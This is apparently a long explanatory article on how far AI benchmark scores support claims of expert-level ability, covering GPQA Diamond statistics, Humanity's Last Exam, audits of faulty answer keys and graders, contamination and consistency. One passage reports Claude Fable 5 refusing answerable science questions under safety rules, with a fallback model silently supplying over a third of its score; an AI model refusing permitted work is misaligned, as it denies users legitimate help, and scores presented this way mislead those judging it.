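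Asking the model each question several times also helps, up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of exam questions and one from chance variation between the model's attempts. Averaging *K* answers to each question divides the second part by *K* but does not change the first. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Halving o1's variance would have raised its lead to 1.9 standard errors. Even if testers had known o1's true score exactly, uncertainty in the panel's score would have limited the lead to 2.3 standard errors.

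The lead also looks weaker because the standard errors may be too small. Each expert presumably answered several questions, so one unusually good or bad expert could shift many of the panel's answers. Miller calls this grouping *clustering*, and found that accounting for it tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared the same passage. Standard errors are often too small for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software understates them by 40% to 60%.

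o1's score also depended on who ran the test. OpenAI used the setting that gave o1 the most computing time. Vals AI, using its own prompts, measured o1 at 73.2%, less than one standard error ahead of the panel. Epoch AI compares developers' reported Diamond scores with its own standardised runs to catch such gaps. So in September 2024, "better than PhDs on this exam" was a reasonable guess, but the published scores were not enough to establish it.

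By 2026, the models' lead over the expert panel was too large to attribute to sampling error, though the comparison may have other problems. A score of 95% has a standard error of 1.5 points, and its 25-point lead over the panel is about 7 times the standard error of the difference. If clustering tripled that standard error, as in the worst of Miller's examples, the lead would still be more than 2 standard errors.

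The best models' Diamond scores are too close together to rank the models reliably. One question is worth about half a percentage point. In Vals AI's table of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.45%, or 189 questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 is ninth with 93.43%, or 185. If the scores are treated as independent samples, Gemini's is not significantly different from that of any of the next 23 models. Comparing Gemini and Claude question by question doesn't establish a significant difference either. In the case most favourable to Gemini, it got everything right that Claude did plus four more questions. If each of those four was equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one one time in eight.

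A long leaderboard also makes false alarms more likely. Someone who compares the leader with 20 equally good rivals, using a 5% threshold each time, has roughly a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference if the comparisons are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method from two models to any number and recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a public implementation of the test, reports uncertainty by listing a standard error beside each model's accuracy.

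### From 39% to saturation

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in November 2023, according to OpenAI's announcement two years later of FrontierScience, a harder set of science problems. The table shows scores since then.

| Model | Date | GPQA Diamond score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | Vals AI |
| o1 | September 2024 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88.1% | Vals AI |
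| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

Grok 4 and GPT-5, which Musk and Altman introduced as PhD-level in everything, both scored comfortably above the expert panel's 70% on GPQA. Those scores were good evidence that the models could answer multiple-choice science questions. GPQA doesn't cover law or history, so the scores aren't evidence of ability in those fields.

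The gains after o1 are smaller mainly because there was less left to gain. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at its second-highest effort setting and 96.1% at its highest, a difference of less than one question. Vals AI has stopped running Diamond on new models because the scores have saturated, and Anthropic also considers it saturated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

A model's high score may also include answers from another model. Vals AI put Claude Fable 5 at 93.18%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) explains that when safety rules made Fable 5 refuse a question, the testing setup passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56%. The older model therefore supplied the correct answers to more than a third of the exam. The higher score is useful for judging what a customer gets with the fallback switched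 on, and the lower one for judging Fable 5 alone with its safeguards active. Neither measures how much biology or chemistry Fable 5 knows, since a model can refuse questions it could answer.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines saturation across 60 text benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest score anybody can expect. The definition rightly leaves out human performance, because a benchmark can still separate models after they outscore human experts. GPQA Diamond did so for more than a year after the first model passed the PhD panel.

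Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

When the gap is small relative to the noise, *R* is near 0 and the index is near 1. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high, and 14 had an index of at least 0.9.

The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the usual formula with its square root, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Diamond's 198 questions then count as 14. With Vals AI's September scores, Diamond's index is 0.97 under their formula but 0.64, or "moderate", under the usual one. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the full count, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the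 same category. "Nearly half" is therefore a fair description of the share of benchmarks that are saturated under their formula, but too high under the usual one.

The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula, since more questions mean less noise. Benchmarks that experts put together seemed to last longer. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

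The index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. Five models that all scored 30% would also get a high value, which Akhtar and colleagues call *stagnation*. On Diamond the top models score near 95%, so it is reasonable to read the high value as near-mastery of the exam. Some of the questions they still miss may be faulty.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known successor is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors built it and described the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries supplied the questions, attracted by a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

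Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, biology and medicine 11%, and the humanities and social sciences 9%. About a quarter are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question requires the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail, and another requires a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

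The organisers considered exact-answer questions only if the leading models of the day failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve these, which left around 6,000 candidates, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from those. The organisers later removed questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find. They also kept a private set of questions to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public set.

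This filter lowered the models' scores, roughly the opposite of the effect Diamond's rule had on its validators' scores. It kept only questions the models had just failed, so low scores were guaranteed at the start: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.0% for o1. The paper says the low scores are partly by design. It also warns that small changes just above zero mean little, because a model may miss a question once and get it right on the next try.

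The filter did not use later models, so some of their improvement over o1 could come from that difference. The effect is probably modest, since Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and still scored only 7.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and selection alone cannot explain so large a rise.

Scores have since more than doubled. The top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the official leaderboard, has 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. The next five models score between 44% and 47% and share second place, because Scale Labs ranks one model above another only when their confidence intervals don't overlap. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* had Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, again with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions without images,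 so the two leaderboards are not strictly comparable. HLE's saturation index is still fairly low, at about 0.34 based on the official scores, even with the generous allowance for noise.

Scale Labs also asks each model how confident it is in every answer. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right half the time has a calibration error of 40 points on those questions. The leader's overall calibration error is 39 points and the runner-up's is 20, compared with more than 80 for most of the models at launch. A specialist's wrong answer does less damage when presented as a guess than when stated with certainty, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

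Scale Labs sets the models' *temperature*, which controls how random their answers are, to zero where it can. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. At zero, a model that would otherwise get a question right 60% of the time may get it right every time, and one that would get it right 40% of the time may always fail. The leaderboard therefore shows how each model performs at that setting, which may differ from what customers see.

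In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a revised edition of HLE with corrections and some harder questions. HLE-Rolling is meant for use once models reach the highest score that the faulty questions in the original allow. Scores on the two editions should not go into one trend line.

The HLE paper refers to a gap between models and the "expert human frontier" but, unlike GPQA, gives no scores from human experts. The contributors together could presumably answer every question, because each wrote the answer to their own, but any one of them would fail most of the exam, since a mathematician, for example, is unlikely to read Palmyrene. A model that scores 55% is therefore far ahead of any individual on the whole exam but may be well behind the relevant specialist on each question. The paper says that a high score would show expert-level performance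 on questions with definite answers, but would not alone suggest an ability to do research independently.

### What a fair expert baseline requires

The first step is to choose which humans take the exam. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That sample suits the paper's purpose of comparing AI with people in general, but it sets far too low a bar for a PhD-level claim. For GPQA, the test-takers should have doctorates in the field of each question, preferably in the same branch, because even experts in one branch often know different things. Recruiting only the top experts in each field would set the bar too high.

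*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is stricter about conditions. People and models should have the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools. If the experts may search the web, the model should have search as well, or the tester should report both results. Equal time is harder to define. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview takes about a minute per Diamond question in Vals AI's tests, while GPQA budgeted fifteen minutes per question for each expert validator. One minute would be far too little for the experts, so a tester could give them fifteen minutes, then an hour, and report how much they improve.

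A comparison with human scores also depends on how many attempts the model made at each problem. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI wrote that a score of 13.9 out of 15 on AIME, an American mathematics competition, would place the model among the country's top 500 students. To get that score, o1 produced 1,000 answers to each problem, and a separate scoring program ranked them. When o1 gave only one answer per problem, as students do, it averaged 11.1.

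Voting can also raise human scores. If three experts each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, at least two of them will be right 78% of the time, slightly above o1's 77.3%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real experts tend to miss the same hard questions, but anyone reporting "human performance" still has to specify whether it means the average expert, the best one or a vote. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of earlier claims about language tests, recommends publishing this along with the number of people who answered each item, their training, and every individual's answers, so that others can work out the best and worst human scores.

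Pay affects how hard people try on a test. GPQA's non-experts, who could earn bonuses, kept working well past their expected time. A panel paid a flat fee might have given up sooner, which would have made the models look better by comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, therefore covers how the testers recruited and paid people and any differences between the human test and the AI test. It also calls for a measure of statistical uncertainty in the human result.

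That uncertainty depends on the number of questions and the number of experts. An unpaired comparison would need about 540 questions, nearly three times as many as Diamond has, for an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 7.5 points at o1's level. But if individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for a panel of ten has a standard error of almost 5 points, no matter how many questions the exam has.

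Few published baselines come with this much information. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports for 101 benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. The audit did not cover text-only exams like GPQA, but the o1 announcement omits similar details. It says that OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs, but not how many, how long they had or what they were paid.

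*STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a report to omit a human baseline if it explains why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offers another point of reference. For HLE, cost would be a weak justification. Paying a suitable specialist for half an hour on each of the 2,500 questions, at GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, would cost $125,000, a quarter of what HLE's organisers offered in prizes. Finding the specialists would be harder, since HLE covers more than a hundred subjects. Recruiting people with deep expertise was difficult for GPQA, as most of them already had good jobs and did not need the extra income.

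## Checking the answer key, the grader and the training data

A tester can run a model correctly and still publish a wrong score if the questions or answer key are faulty, the grader rejects correct answers, or the questions were in the model's training data (contamination). Faulty questions and overly strict graders mostly lower scores, while contamination raises them.

### The physics audit

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six physics benchmarks. The team, mostly at Yale University, had noticed that models scored poorly on these tests, but physicists who used the same models reported good results.

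Three of the benchmarks resemble ordinary exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to the level of the Physics Olympiad, and PRISM-Physics has more advanced problems. Specialists wrote original questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. CritPt has about 70 challenges modelled on entry-level research projects. More than 50 physicists wrote the challenges and kept them unpublished, according to Epoch AI. The audit left out questions with images.

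Auditors gave each case one of three labels. In a *model error*, the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a *grader error*, the question and key are sound, but the grader rejected a correct answer. In a *benchmark error*, the question or key is defective, for instance because the question omits an assumption that a solver needs and can't infer.

The team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, then audited only the 250 that the model failed. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two. Physics PhD students reviewed the failures. They saw each question, the answer key, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI.

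Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, whether or not the model had failed them. The team lacked experts for the other 14. One specialist reviewed each question and had instructions to sketch an approach before reading any reference solution.

The auditors attributed 143 of the 250 failures to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. On PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, 148 of the 152 audited cases were not due to model errors.

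Some of the defects are easy to see. One PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance or speed, and the answer key lists 33 nanoseconds. An HLE question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. This ratio can't be negative, but the key is −√2. The question's writer did the algebra correctly until the last line, which should give 2 − √2. A CritPt challenge asks for an energy to three decimal places without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

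The clearest grader error is in PHYBench. In one problem, the solver has to find the tension in a rope around three identical balls on a smooth surface, with a fourth ball of the same weight *P* resting on top of them. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the key has √6*P*/18. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows. PHYBench's grader measures how many edits separate two formulas, and it scored the answer as zero.

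Rule-based graders caused 40 of the 56 audited failures on PHYBench and 48 of the 74 on PRISM-Physics. HLE and UGPhysics use a language model as a judge, at least as a backup, and the auditors found only four grader errors on HLE and three on UGPhysics.

### More correct answers or fewer questions?

After the audit, the team retested the models on the corrected benchmarks and graded all six with a language-model judge adapted from HLE's. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The last column shows the average number of correct answers per attempt at the whole test, which is the score multiplied by the number of questions.

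| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

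All the scores are mean@4 except CritPt's original 32.3%, a mean@5 score from Artificial Analysis.

On HLE-Physics, the model gave slightly fewer correct answers after the correction than before. Its score rose by 31 points only because the test lost 86 questions. On CMT-Benchmark, which lost one question, it gave about 12 more correct answers. According to the appendix, the team excluded every HLE-Physics question that the auditors found faulty, but repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark, so the model could still earn marks on those.

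Excluding faulty questions is fair, since a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to match a wrong answer key. But the HLE-Physics result then depends entirely on whether the excluded questions were correctly labelled as faulty, because removing any 86 failed questions would have raised the score by about as much. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24 of them. In 13 of those disagreements, one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each case.

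Even if the third review wrongly excluded all 13 and the model would have failed every one, the corrected score would be about 71% instead of 79%, still far above 47%. But the disagreement rate can't reveal mistakes that the reviewers shared, and the AI-written review they all saw could have caused some.

Repairing a question has a different drawback, as it may make the question easier. In one CMT-Benchmark question, the solver must pick which of four statements about a model of magnetism are true. The original key was *a* and *c*, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose *a* and *b*. After a specialist added the missing assumptions, both the key and GPT-5.6 Sol's answer became *a*, *b* and *c*. The new question is better, but it states conditions that the solver previously had to supply. Ansari and colleagues say their changes didn't simplify the physics, but that is a matter of judgement.

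Scores rose more on CritPt than on the other two expert-written tests, and its rise is the hardest to interpret. The official key is private, so the specialists worked out their own answers. Before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they reviewed, so the repairs and two exclusions account for only about 5 points of the rise.

The choice of challenges can't explain much of the gap either. Even if the model had failed all 14 challenges that the specialists skipped, its official score on the other 56 would have been only 40%. At least 42 points must therefore come from differences in the key, the grader or the way the testers ran the model. Ansari and colleagues suspect the grader, which is plausible given PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, but the official results give only a total, so nobody can look up which answers the grader rejected. The specialists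 were also allowed to use AI tools. If a tool made the same mistake as GPT-5.6 Sol and the specialist missed it, the model would get credit for that mistake under the new key.

A second set of corrections gives the result some support. Ansari and colleagues describe an audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for which experts corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. Anthropic was testing its own model, with a different judge and different corrections, so the close match with 87.5% is partly a coincidence. Still, the two groups corrected CritPt separately, and both got scores far above the official ones.

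### What an audit of failures misses

On four of the six benchmarks, nobody reviewed the 252 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol passed, so the review could raise the model's score but not lower it. The model probably matched a wrong answer key on some of those questions, and the grader may have accepted some wrong answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another audit of HLE, helps to estimate the size of the problem. It corrected the question or key of many items and compared models' scores before and after. On the uncorrected versions of these items, the models had still earned between 8% and 20% of the marks. If GPT-5.6 Sol passed 20% of the faulty questions in HLE-Physics, the 86 it failed would imply about 21 more that it passed. Removing those as well would lower its corrected score from 79% to about 74%, and counting the 13 disputed questions as failures would lower it further,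 to about 65%. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the original 47% was much too low, even if the audit that produced the 79% favoured the model.

The selection also makes the corrected scores a poor basis for ranking models. The team chose questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so a faulty question that only Claude Fable 5 failed stayed in the test and counts against Fable. On HLE-Physics the two models were almost level before the audit, at 47.3% and 47.0%, and the selection may explain why they were 3 points apart afterwards.

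The original scores could also give a misleading ranking. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was last of the three main models, 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the new judge and without the faulty questions, it was narrowly first. A strict grader can lower a model's score more if the model writes its formulas in an unusual form.

After all the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 45 questions wrong in at least three of its four attempts. On one question, it found the right three numbers (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. On another, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the landing points of a projectile's fragments, although the fragments could land at different times. Ansari and colleagues concluded that the model often had the relevant physics knowledge but didn't check what the question asked or whether a result applied.

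### How many of HLE's answers are wrong?

HLE's filter kept only questions that leading models had failed. This made HLE unusually prone to wrong keys, because a model nearly always "fails" a question whose key is wrong. Suppose 4% of the 70,000 attempted submissions, or 2,800, had a wrong key. Almost all of them would have passed the filter, and since only about 13,000 questions passed in total, more than a fifth of those would have had a wrong key. The human reviewers were unlikely to catch every wrong key, because the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full.

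In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions. It checked 321 text-only questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

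HLE's organisers responded in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. From two audits of their own, each on 200 questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The latter figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which is close to what FutureHouse did and found. In several cases, all but one reviewer had missed a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the question.

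The organisers also pointed out that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. This is a reasonable defence of the contributors' expertise but a less convincing one of the benchmark, because a specialist who relied on the published evidence would be marked wrong.

Zhai and colleagues at the technology company Alibaba had all 2,500 HLE questions reviewed by two outside teams of experts and a group of internal reviewers, with help from language models. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which graders ignore, and "uncertain" often meant that the reviewers lacked the right expertise, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain should not all be counted as wrong.

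The scores give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the whole text-only test and 38 points on the questions whose wording or key had changed. If the other questions contributed nothing to the gain, the changed ones make up about 26% of the test, and most of the other models' scores give the same figure. Estimates of the share of faulty questions in HLE therefore run from 15% to roughly a quarter. The share is probably higher in physics, where the Yale-led audit found 86 of 202 questions (43%) faulty, even though nobody had checked the ones that the model passed.

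Zhai and colleagues' corrected key may lean towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but language models proposed some of the repairs after being given earlier model responses. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, two of which were in the comparison, but the corrections didn't obviously favour Qwen. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8 points, about as much as its rivals.

Like HLE, FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, contained errors. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI corrected 42% of the set. Scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

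### The accuracy ceiling

After Twitter users found a flawed GPQA question and doubted the whole test, David Rein, GPQA's lead organiser, argued in a post for NYU that a benchmark with mistakes can still be useful. He proposed using the rate at which experts agree with the answers as a ceiling. On the full GPQA collection, experts agreed with the question writers 74% of the time, so up to 26% of the questions may be faulty. As long as models score below 74%, he argued, a rising score mostly reflects better ability in science, assuming that models learn to answer the sound questions first. Above 74%, gains may mean that models are getting better at predicting the writers' mistakes.

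The flawed question shows how this can happen. It was about quantum computing, and it misused a technical term and had an error in one of the formulas. A physicist told Rein that he could still see which option the writer had in mind, because the others broke basic rules. A model can learn to do the same, and it can also learn common misconceptions that question writers share. Rein considers this a useful skill, but it isn't the ability that GPQA is supposed to measure.

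For GPQA Diamond, the ceiling is between 74% and 100%. Its selection rule removed questions on which the experts disagreed, but an expert can agree with the key for the wrong reason. Rein guessed that this was rare, and recent model scores fit his guess. If a model answered every sound question correctly and matched the key on a quarter of the faulty ones by luck, a score of 95.5% would mean that about 12 questions, or 6% of Diamond, are faulty. The share could be larger only if the model matches faulty keys more often than chance, which is the behaviour Rein described.

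Rein's argument works well for comparing models with each other but less well for comparing a model with a fixed standard, because faulty keys lower scores at every level, not just near the top. If a quarter of HLE is faulty, a model that scores 55% may be answering between two thirds and three quarters of the sound questions correctly, depending on how often it matches the faulty keys.

A tester who corrects the models' scores for faulty keys should correct the experts' scores too. Ansari and colleagues don't report how physicists score on the corrected physics tests under the same conditions as the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's 79% on HLE-Physics is good evidence that the model can solve hard, well-posed physics problems, but it doesn't show whether the model beats physicists at them.

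### Has the model seen the exam?

Contamination is harder to check, because companies rarely publish their training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used three indirect methods to look for it on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and all six are well behind the best models of 2026.

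They first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the top search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The contamination rate was 13.8% overall, 18.1% in science and technology subjects, and 66.7% in philosophy. The philosophy figure is based on six of nine questions, so it could easily be a fluke.

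A question can also be on the web without being in a model's training data, or be in the data without helping the model. Reddy and Karmakar estimated that contamination raised science and technology scores by 5.4 points, but they did not measure the effect. They got this figure by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

They then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions from six subjects. It wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version, which described people or things without naming them. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on both. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

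The drop has other possible explanations. A question about "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" takes one more step than a question about Lincoln, so a student who had never seen either might also do worse on it. GPT-4o may also have damaged some questions while rewriting them, and it was the only model that did no worse on either version. To rule out these explanations, the experiment would have needed a control group of new questions that no model could have seen, rewritten in the same way.

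Average accuracy on the original questions is also inconsistent, at 61.5% in one table and 66.0% in another, so the drop could be either 7 points or 11.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, hardly better than guessing among four options, so something may have gone wrong with that model's test.

For the third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar asked the model to restore a hidden wrong answer option in one task and a hidden word from the question in the other. They counted a question as memorised if the model reproduced at least half of the option's words or the exact missing word. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions.

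That figure is almost certainly too high, because many missing words are easy to guess. If three options are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the fourth is probably "neither I nor II". Reddy and Karmakar compared the results with random guessing from a whole vocabulary, but they should have compared them with how often a model can fill similar gaps in questions it has never seen. DeepSeek-R1 again produced a strange result, partially matching 77% of the hidden options but exactly matching none. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a special kind of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote long responses that shared words with the option but could never match it exactly.

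The strongest evidence is that the other five models reproduced between 13% and 21% of the hidden wrong options word for word. Some of those were guessable too, but it would be surprising if all were. The three methods don't all agree about which subjects are most contaminated, although Reddy and Karmakar say they do. The humanities appeared least contaminated in the web search and the hidden-option test, but rewording the questions lowered scores in ethics, a humanities subject, as much as in any other subject. Their experiments make some memorisation of MMLU likely but don't show how much it raises any model's score.

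New or unpublished questions offer a better test. Memorisation can't easily explain the high corrected scores on CritPt, because its challenges are original and its official answers are private. HLE's public questions are less secure, even for a model that trained before they came out. In the physics audit, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could search the web while it took HLE-Physics, so it might have found the published key.

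### Do companies inflate their own scores?

A company could also report a better score than outsiders can reproduce, for instance by taking the model's most common answer over many attempts without disclosing it. Epoch AI checked for this by comparing eight reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs. It chose the best model it had tested from each developer, and the models all dated from 2023 to 2025.

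The reported scores were close to Epoch AI's: 85.7% and 84.5% for GPT-5, 87.5% and 87.0% for Grok 4, and 71.5% and 71.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The largest gap in a company's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral's score came from an outside tester that the company endorsed, and was 2.7 points lower than Epoch AI's. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

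Epoch AI's test could have missed exaggerations smaller than about 4 to 6 points, because the standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points. Six of the seven companies' self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and all seven averaged a little over a point higher. That could be chance, or companies may choose slightly more favourable settings. The difference is much smaller than the 31 points that faulty questions took off GPT-5.6 Sol's HLE-Physics score. An independent run also can't detect a wrong answer key or contamination, because it uses the same questions and model as the company's run.

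### A checklist

A reader who wants to know whether to trust a score can go through these checks in order, starting with the quickest.

1. Look for an independent run of the same model version with the same tools and number of attempts. A gap of one or two points is normal.
2. Look for an audit of the benchmark, and use its error rate to estimate the ceiling. Ignore small differences between models that score near or above it.
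3. Find out how the grader works. If it compares text or formulas by fixed rules, read a sample of the answers it rejected.
4. If the score comes from a corrected benchmark, multiply the old and new scores by the number of questions. This shows whether the model gave more correct answers or the test got shorter.
5. Check whether the auditors also reviewed answers that the grader had accepted. If they didn't, treat the corrected score as probably a little high.
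6. Compare the benchmark's publication date with the model's knowledge cutoff, and find out whether the model could search the web. Give more weight to results on new or unpublished questions.
7. Compare the score with a human one only if the experts answered the same version of the questions, with the same key and the same grading.

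## Testing whether the ability holds in every field and on every attempt

An exam score is an average, even when the answer key and grader are sound. Altman's claim about an expert "in anything" is much stronger, because it includes the model's weakest field. A user who asks a question only once may also get the model's worst attempt at it.

### What an average hides

A high average can hide a field in which a model almost always fails. A model that scores 95% in 99 fields and 3.5% in the hundredth still averages 94.1%. Gaps of that size exist. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a picture. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, at 10.6%, and failed every puzzle in 11 of the 17 categories. Three people averaged 96.1%.

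A tester should therefore report each field separately. o1's score on GPQA Diamond was 28 points lower in chemistry than in physics. But the lowest score in a long list is partly bad luck. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 fields, and the tester asks 50 questions per field, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be around 82%. The tester can correct for this by giving the model new questions in its apparently weakest field and relying on the second score.

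Averaging over attempts also hides how consistent a model is. Suppose two models both have a mean@4 of 50%. One gets the same half of the questions right every time, while the other has an even chance of getting any question right on each attempt. Their pass@4 scores are 50% and 94%, so the erratic model looks far better. To measure consistency, testers use *pass^k*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all *k* attempts. On pass^4, the steady model still scores 50%, but the erratic one scores 6%.

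GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass@4 above 90% on all six corrected physics benchmarks, but its mean@4 was as low as 79%. Ansari and colleagues consider mean@4 a better guide to how the model does on a single attempt.

Rare errors take many attempts to find. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a mistake. A tester therefore needs roughly 300 clean attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

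### Small errors in long tasks

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes all *n* steps correctly with probability *p*^*n*. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time, and it needs about 99.5% per step to succeed 90% of the time.

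Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent, a model that is 96% accurate on each step will fail more than half of tasks with 17 or more steps, and one that is 98% accurate will fail more than half of those with 35 or more.

Errors often aren't independent, though. At the extreme, a model might misunderstand 5% of jobs completely and do the rest perfectly. It would also get 95% of steps right, but would complete 95% of the jobs.

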